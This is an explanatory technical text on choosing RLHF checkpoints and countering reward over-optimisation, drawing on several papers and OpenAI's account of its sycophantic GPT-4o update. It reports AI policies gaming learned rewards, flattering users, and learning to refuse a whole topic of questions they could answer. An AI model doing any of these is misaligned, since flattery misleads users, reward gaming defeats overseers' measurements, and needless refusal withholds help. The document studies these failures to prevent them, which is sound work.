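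Sometimes the finalists are too close to tell apart. In the invented run, the true gains at steps 240 and 280 are 1.15 and 1.16, so people would prefer the later checkpoint 50.25% of the time, and detecting that preference would take about 160,000 comparisons. The earliest checkpoint is then the sensible choice because it has usually drifted least from the reference model. In this run, step 240 also has the best mathematics score of the three finalists.

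### Confirming the winner

A team needs separate prompts for training, selection and confirmation, because only data that played no part in the choice can give an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, fixes its choice of checkpoint before the final evaluation. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, trained a model to repair faulty machine-learning code. They took the checkpoint with the highest held-out validation score from each reinforcement learning run and tested it on a benchmark whose code and data were absent from training.

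*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step of its GRPO runs and uses a set of questions to choose among them. These questions come from a new run of the program that generated the training questions, minus any that also appear in the training data. All checkpoints of a model answer the same questions, none of which appear in the four test benchmarks.

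That separation removes selection bias from the test results, but the judge that scores the answers to the selection questions also provides the training reward. In RLHF, this would favour whichever checkpoint best exploits the reward model, so a held-out reward model should score the answers instead.

The selected version will usually score lower in the confirmation test than it did during selection, and this alone is no cause for concern. It needs to beat the starting model, or the version already in use, on the same fresh prompts. If it doesn't, the team can try the runner-up, but each further test on the same data brings back some of the selection bias.

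### How much the selection rule changes the results

Selection rules can shift published results by more than the differences between the methods under study. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* compares four ways of deciding where to branch a partly written solution during training. With three models and two subjects, this makes 24 runs. The paper recomputed all of them under three rules:

- keep the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks
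- take each benchmark's result from whichever checkpoint did best on it
- use the same fixed step for all runs in a group.

Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark raised scores by an average of 0.52 points over using the single best checkpoint. But one row of results can then combine scores from up to three different models, so no single model may have achieved them all. Reporting peak scores instead of scores at a fixed step added 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own methods.

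Luck could explain much of that gain. In the mathematics runs with OLMo-3-7B, randomness in the sampled answers gives the average score a standard error of up to about one point. Each of these runs had 17 to 23 evaluations. If the policy had not changed, the best of twenty evaluations would still have scored up to 1.9 points higher than a typical one. The paper reports results on the same benchmarks it used to choose the saved version, so these results can't show how much of the gain is real.

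The paper's main conclusion for mathematics held under all three rules, because its methods had the highest average on every model, but smaller differences did not hold. With OLMo-3-7B, its two methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints but 21.2% each at the fixed step. A one-point difference between two training methods is therefore a reason to check how each result's checkpoint was picked.

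### Choosing without a validation set

Evaluating every checkpoint takes time and requires suitable prompts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use only the training log instead. For every answer of T tokens, they compute

uncertainty = −(1/T) × Σ log p

where p is the probability that the policy gave to each token. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.11, and with probabilities of 0.5 it would be 0.69. They average this over the eight answers to each prompt. A checkpoint's score is the mean reward on the most uncertain few percent of the prompts from the 100 steps before it. With eight prompts per step, the top 3% is just 24 prompts.

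The idea is that good results on hard problems distinguish checkpoints better than results on easy ones, which most checkpoints solve. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with three models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. Testing the three models on four benchmarks gave 12 results per training set. The method's choice was best or tied for best in 6 of the 12 results for the first set, 9 for the second and 5 for the third.

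Across all 36 results, the checkpoints chosen by the method averaged 19.9% accuracy. Keeping the last checkpoint gave 18.7%, choosing by validation reward gave 18.5%, and choosing by training reward gave 18.4%. About 60% of the gain over the last checkpoint comes from AMC 2023, the smallest benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also used MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, to tune the percentage of prompts, which may slightly inflate the method's accuracy.

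The weak result for validation reward is surprising. A likely reason is that the validation problems resembled the training problems, while the benchmarks were mostly harder. The prompts used to choose a saved version should therefore resemble the tasks people will use the model for.

The method needs two changes before it would suit RLHF. It relies on the training reward, so it would miss any fault in the reward model. An engineer could instead score the logged answers with a held-out reward model, which takes little compute because the answers already exist. Each checkpoint's score also comes from different prompts, and a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. Subtracting the starting model's average score on each prompt would give them a common baseline. Nobody appears to have tested the method with these changes.

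*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* considers another signal that needs no correct answers. All the checkpoints answer the same prompts, and the one that most often gives the most common answer scores highest. This works for short answers that a program can match, but not for essays or advice. It could also mislead in an over-optimised run, where most of the checkpoints may share the same fault.

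### Amazon's Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, into an assistant. After supervised fine-tuning, the team ran six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, programming, instruction following and tool use. RLHF came last because a policy can game a learned reward more easily than a checkable one, and starting late shortens its exposure to the learned reward. But in this order, no later stage can repair damage from RLHF, so the choice of checkpoint matters more.

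From supervised fine-tuning, the team kept the checkpoint at step 3,799 of 7,112, because test scores had levelled off during the first pass over the data even though the training loss kept falling. From the programming stage, it kept step 33, where accuracy on the LiveCodeBench benchmark peaked at 75.9%. The team also reported that peak as the stage's result, so selection bias has probably inflated it slightly.

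#### The RLHF run

The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. The team needed several attempts to find suitable prompts. Training on unfiltered prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data noticeably harmed programming and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, another public dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run used 75,815 prompts from Bai and colleagues' data, after the team removed examples with missing or degenerate answers.

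A length penalty lowered the score of overlong answers, but only if the score was positive, so the penalty depended on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Even the preferred answers in the original data scored −4.23 on average, so the penalty would not have applied to an overlong answer with a typical score for that data, though the policy's own answers may well have scored higher.

Every five steps, Chang and colleagues recorded the reward model's average score on the prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. They released the version from iteration 29 but do not say how they chose it. By then the policy had been trained on about 23,000 prompts, at 768 per iteration, which is less than a third of the training set.

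#### What changed

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an early version of GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The model improved greatly in creative writing but still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which scored 60.3%.

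The score the team monitored was a weak check, because it came from the same reward model that trained the policy. The prompts also came from the benchmark on which the team later reported its main gains. If the team used that score to choose iteration 29, the reported gains are slightly too high.

The bias is too small to explain gains of 6 and 14 points, though. The team ran about six evaluations up to iteration 29. If six versions are equally good, the highest score among them is on average 1.3 standard errors too high. Even if the team had chosen directly by win rate, and each win rate had a standard error of 2 points, the bias would be about 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore did prefer the new answers, although it may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model.

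The evidence that other skills survived is weaker. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and two evaluations of one earlier checkpoint on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points. The 1.3-point fall on AIME 2024 could easily be noise, but a real loss of 3 points could also have produced it. The results for this stage include no programming test, although programming had suffered in the trial with unfiltered prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the success rate fell from 67.8% after coding-agent training to 65.6% in the final model. Another stage came between coding-agent training and RLHF, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

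The team could have answered that question by running a programming benchmark before and after RLHF. They could also have chosen the checkpoint more reliably by scoring the answers they had already generated with a second public reward model, and by using the Arena-Hard prompts only for the final test.

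## When stopping is not enough, and what can be added

A stopping rule can only choose among the versions of the model that a run produces. Sometimes none of them is good enough, because performance on two goals peaked at different times or the reward was faulty from the start. In other runs a good version exists, but every check scores a worse one higher. In either case, the engineer has to change the reward, the preference data or the training method.

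### Goals that peak at different times

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues over-optimised their policies for harmlessness while probably under-optimising them for helpfulness. They think harmlessness is easier to learn. A policy can earn a very high harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying that it can't answer, whereas being helpful takes a different answer for every request.

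The data collection method added to the problem. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, because the team wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of excellent replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the danger and try to change the user's mind. The team planned to have workers pick the best answer in future.

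Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the quality lost by using a single stopping point for all prompts. Suppose that quality follows the formula on both sensitive and ordinary requests, but peaks at step 100 on sensitive requests and at step 300 on ordinary ones.

| Stopping point | Share of peak gain on sensitive requests | Share of peak gain on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
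| Step 100 | 100% | 70% |
| Step 150 | 89% | 85% |
| Step 200 | 61% | 94% |
| Step 300 | −30% | 100% |

Stopping at step 150 is a tolerable compromise, but it loses more than 10% on both measures. By step 300, answers to sensitive requests are worse than before training. The team used more helpfulness prompts, which brings the two peaks closer together in training. The right mix of prompts then depends on the length of the run, so changing one requires adjusting the other.

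### A separate limit for each reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each reward its own target and train the policy to stay there. They use the term "proxy point" for the score at which true quality begins to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward (METEOR) measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

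Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. Because the two rewards are correlated, raising one also changes how high the other can go before quality falls. The targets for both rewards were therefore set together, at the highest point of a surface fitted to predict quality from the two scores. These targets worked better than the peaks found for each reward separately.

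Training then combines the advantages as follows:

advantage = A_near + w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂

A_near is the advantage for staying close to the reference model, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two rewards. During the run, the algorithm raises a reward's weight while that reward is below its target and lowers it while the reward is above. In the version that did best, a weight can go down to −1, so a reward that has overshot its target starts to count against the policy. The natural end point of the run is then the policy closest to the reference model among those that meet both targets. This should also limit random drift, at least in the answers to the training prompts, because a change that helps with neither target only adds to the KL distance.

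Two versions of the method produced better text than PPO with fixed weights, averaged over five runs each. The comparison was fair in that both approaches had ten preliminary runs, to find the targets or to tune the weights. The best version also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. With targets 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and with targets 10% too high, the policy over-optimised. (These are large errors. The intent score only moved between about 0.44 and 0.50 in the preliminary runs, so 10% covers most of that range.)

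Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run. Their algorithm trains the policy to one pair of targets, measures quality, and uses the results so far to choose the next pair. This took twice as many steps as a normal run but avoided the ten preliminary runs. Some searches ended at a local peak, and the team warns that the range of sensible targets was small, so a search may have started near a good pair by luck.

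Like a stopping rule, the method needs measurements of true quality. A team that already has people compare checkpoints could sort the results by prompt type and, for each type, set the target to the training score at which quality peaked. The evidence comes from one small dialogue task with two automatic rewards, so it is uncertain whether this works with large models and learned reward models.

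### When every check misses the same fault

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

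The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour an answer that agrees with them.

| Check before release | Result |
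|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the numbers, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

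The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had just become part of the reward, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on it. A held-out reward model trained on other users' ratings would have had the same weakness, and choosing checkpoints by its score might have selected the most flattering one. Stopping earlier would not necessarily have helped either, since the company blames the mixture of rewards and does not mention the length of training.

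After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. An engineer can apply the same principle to a training run by deciding beforehand that a tester's unexplained doubt pauses the run until someone has looked into it. The account contains no figures, so we can't tell from it how reliable such doubts are. Testers asked to look for problems will presumably also raise false alarms, but pausing a run is far less disruptive than withdrawing a release.

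### What several reward models can fix

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean,

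reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The following invented example uses five reward models and a λ of 0.5.

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Answer B | 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Four of the five reward models score answer B higher. Answer A still has the higher mean because of one extreme score, so a policy could exploit the faulty reward model. Both cautious methods rank answer B higher.

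Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters for 3,000 steps of PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to judge true quality. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Without a KL penalty, cautious ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles prevented it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 for the same effect, which made the final policy clearly worse.

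Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

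This disagreement makes an ensemble useful, so its members should differ in their pretraining. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, those picked by an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Ensembles with different pretraining also did best in PPO training and over-optimised least often.

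The result also matters for held-out reward models. In these runs, scores from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data showed little over-optimisation, while evaluations by PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, showed more. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two sets of reward models in Bai and colleagues' robustness test shared their pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated over-optimisation.

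### What they can't fix

Every reward model in the ensemble shared some faults. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, whether people had preferred those answers or not. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a text that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors.

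Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble measures uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimates it for answers far from the training data. For example, all five reward models may extend a slight preference for length to summaries much longer than any in their training data. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the more general point that disagreement gives information about the errors of individual judges but not about an error they all share.

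The simulation by Coste and colleagues probably looks better for this reason. Its label errors were random, whereas people's errors often favour certain kinds of answer.

Combining different language models does not necessarily help either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average of four models' log-probabilities that a solution was right. One was the model in training, and three came from different developers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward curve was smoother than with a single model, which made the run look better than it was. The experiment used a plain average, so it doesn't show what a more cautious combination would have done.

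A shared fault can also remove a whole topic while the usual averages look normal. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Language models judged the answers. To discourage guessing, the strictest setting accepted only the 35% of answers that a judge rated most likely to be correct.

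Of 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 12 of them correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 steps, the model was tested on questions outside the training set. It refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known, but still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still had the knowledge.

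The loss did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Models that were trained with random rejections and refused equally often had nearly the same totals, but their refusals were spread differently across topics. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same damage, and the two models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals.

To show that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The model refused 5% of questions about former capitals outside the training set when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. An RLHF model could similarly learn to refuse questions on a topic if its reward model gives low scores to the few answers on that topic.

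An engineer can catch this with a guard metric by breaking it down by topic and counting refusals on questions that the starting model answered correctly. Yue and Vance also tried a reward without a judge, which rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. On new questions, the model scored within 0.2 points out of 100, on average, of one trained with the correct answers, and it lost only about one in ten of the former capitals. But this reward relies on short answers that a program can match, so it would not work for advice or essays.

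### When the reward model is out of date

As the policy improves, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Iterated RLHF deals with this by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

Each week, Bai and colleagues added new comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. They used several checkpoints at once partly to keep the data varied, because RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike. The comparisons became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of the original test pairs but only 67% of those from the latest policies.

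The team ran a controlled test to find out whether the new data helped because it was newer or only because there was more of it. One policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used a reward model trained on an equally large set, split evenly between original comparisons, comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and comparisons of answers from recent RLHF policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore save part of it for comparing answers from its trained policies.

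Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, and each begins with a reward model as good as the first, the total gain is

R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the earlier example values (α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48), one round gains 1.79 standard deviations. The second round adds 1.24, the third 0.73 and the fourth 0.52. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It must eventually fail, because otherwise more rounds would raise the gain without limit.

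When Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of RLHF, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts, most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size mixture from different rounds. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the newest one, although ensembles came closer to the best method when the reward models were larger.

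Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous policy and moves it only a short distance. The simulated rounds moved it too far, so policies that continued from the previous round did not recover. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a mixture of the policy's parameters before and after training. Those policies improved steadily on average but never caught up with policies that restarted from the reference model, so restarting is the safer choice.

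Some over-optimisation remained even after four rounds with the best method, so each round still needs a stopping rule.

### Stopping compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also limits how far a policy moves, so an engineer might use it in place of a stopping rule. Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalties, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached, not on the strength of the penalty. With a penalty, the gold score levelled off sooner, which affected quality the same way as stopping early.

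If stopping early and adding a KL penalty are equivalent, stopping takes less compute. A single run without a penalty passes through every distance from the initial policy up to its final one, so the engineer can compare its checkpoints, while each penalty strength needs a separate run. But a penalty keeps the policy near its final distance, so the exact moment of stopping matters less.

A policy that passes 20 nats on its way to 80 has probably not found the best answers available at 20 nats, so a penalty should do better. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, penalised policies had higher training scores at the same distance, as expected, but their gold scores were no higher. The additional optimisation apparently only exploited the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues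 warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before the run.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* shows that a strong penalty is better than a weak one if nobody stops the run, but not that a penalty is better than stopping. In runs that continued for two passes over the data, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the training score but improved the win rate. The downside of the strong penalty that Coste and colleagues needed for a single reward model suggests that stopping is better, as does the detector-based test in which a stopped policy beat the best of eight penalties.

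A KL penalty opposes any change to the answers, including random changes that don't affect the score, which is an advantage that gold scores can't measure. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a penalty kept its abilities at a learning rate that destroyed them without one. But training measures the KL distance only on answers to the training prompts, so a penalty does little to protect skills that those prompts don't require. A small penalty combined with a stopping rule and guard metrics is a reasonable default.

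### Penalties that change during the run

With an adaptive penalty, the engineer chooses a target for the KL distance and the program adjusts the penalty's coefficient. In the version Moskovitz and colleagues used for ordinary PPO, the coefficient rises while the distance is above the target and falls while it is below.

An adaptive KL coefficient can make the reward fall in the middle of a healthy run. Suppose the target is 10 nats, and the coefficient starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% per step while the KL distance is above the target. After about 80 such steps, the coefficient has grown fivefold, to 0.1.

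| | Score | KL distance | Coefficient | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coefficient rises | 2.0 | 15 nats | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Coefficient has risen, policy unchanged | 2.0 | 15 nats | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Policy has moved back | 1.7 | 10 nats | 0.10 | 0.7 |

The total reward drops from 1.7 to 0.5 without any change in the policy. In practice, the policy moves back toward the reference model while the coefficient is still rising, which lowers the score too. A rule that stops after several declines would end the run even though the penalty is working as intended. Conversely, if the distance is below the target, the coefficient falls and the total reward can rise even if the answers haven't improved.

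The engineer should therefore log the score, the KL distance and the coefficient separately, and apply the plateau test to the score alone. If the score and the KL distance fall together while the coefficient rises, the penalty is the likely cause. It is more serious if the held-out score falls while the KL distance stays steady. It is also better to wait until the coefficient has settled before deciding that a run has plateaued.

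### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Over-optimisation defeats a plateau test because the training score can keep rising indefinitely. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* removes this possibility by replacing the score with

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(r_ref − r))

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer. It can't exceed 1. Raising the lead over the reference answer from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The policy therefore has little to gain from extreme scores, where reward models are least reliable.

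In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma2-2B, an open Google model, for one pass over about 33,000 examples. They compared nine versions of PPO by their final policies' length-adjusted win rates against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7% |
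| Score rescaled to the range between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference probability | 70.8% |

Before turning to advantage normalisation, Kutalev and Markoff tried rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation, which did not help. Three of the four versions missing from the table also ended at or near zero, and the fourth reached 47.6%.

These figures overstate the benefit for a team that stops in time, because they compare the policies at the end of the run. According to the paper, the new reward had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the timing of the stop matters less. The training reward also levels off during this period, so a plateau is again a usable signal to stop.

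The ceiling was less useful in some settings. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with the ordinary score as well. The effect was also smaller with GRPO than with PPO, which the researchers attribute to GRPO having no value model for large rewards to destabilise. Normalisation may be another reason. If all the answers to a prompt have leads between 4 and 5, their rewards differ by at most 0.01, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales these differences back up. An engineer who wants the reward to flatten would therefore need to leave out that division.

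A ceiling doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so a policy that flatters users could still reach a preference probability near 1.

| Failure | What to add | Evidence for it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals peak at different times | A separate target for each reward | Moskovitz and colleagues: better than fixed weights on a small dialogue task | Setting the targets takes measurements of true quality |
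| Every check rewards the same bad behaviour | A test for that behaviour, and testers who can halt a release | OpenAI: testers' doubts were the only warning | Faults that no one notices or tests for |
| One reward model overrates some answers | A cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty | Coste and colleagues: no over-optimisation in simulation | Errors that all the reward models share |
| A topic disappears while averages look normal | Results by topic, compared with the starting model | Yue and Vance: totals hid the loss of a whole topic | Topics missing from the test |
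| The reward model has not seen answers like the policy's | New comparisons, pooled with the old ones | Bai and colleagues: better policy from equally large data | Small gains after about three rounds |
| The policy drifts too far before anyone stops it | A KL penalty | Gao and colleagues: same effect on quality as stopping early | Harmful changes that need little drift |
| An adaptive penalty lowers the reward in mid-run | Separate logs of score, KL distance and coefficient | Follows from the formula for the total reward | Choosing the KL target |
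| The training score never levels off | A ceiling on the reward | *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*: quality stays high for longer | Little improvement in the best checkpoint |
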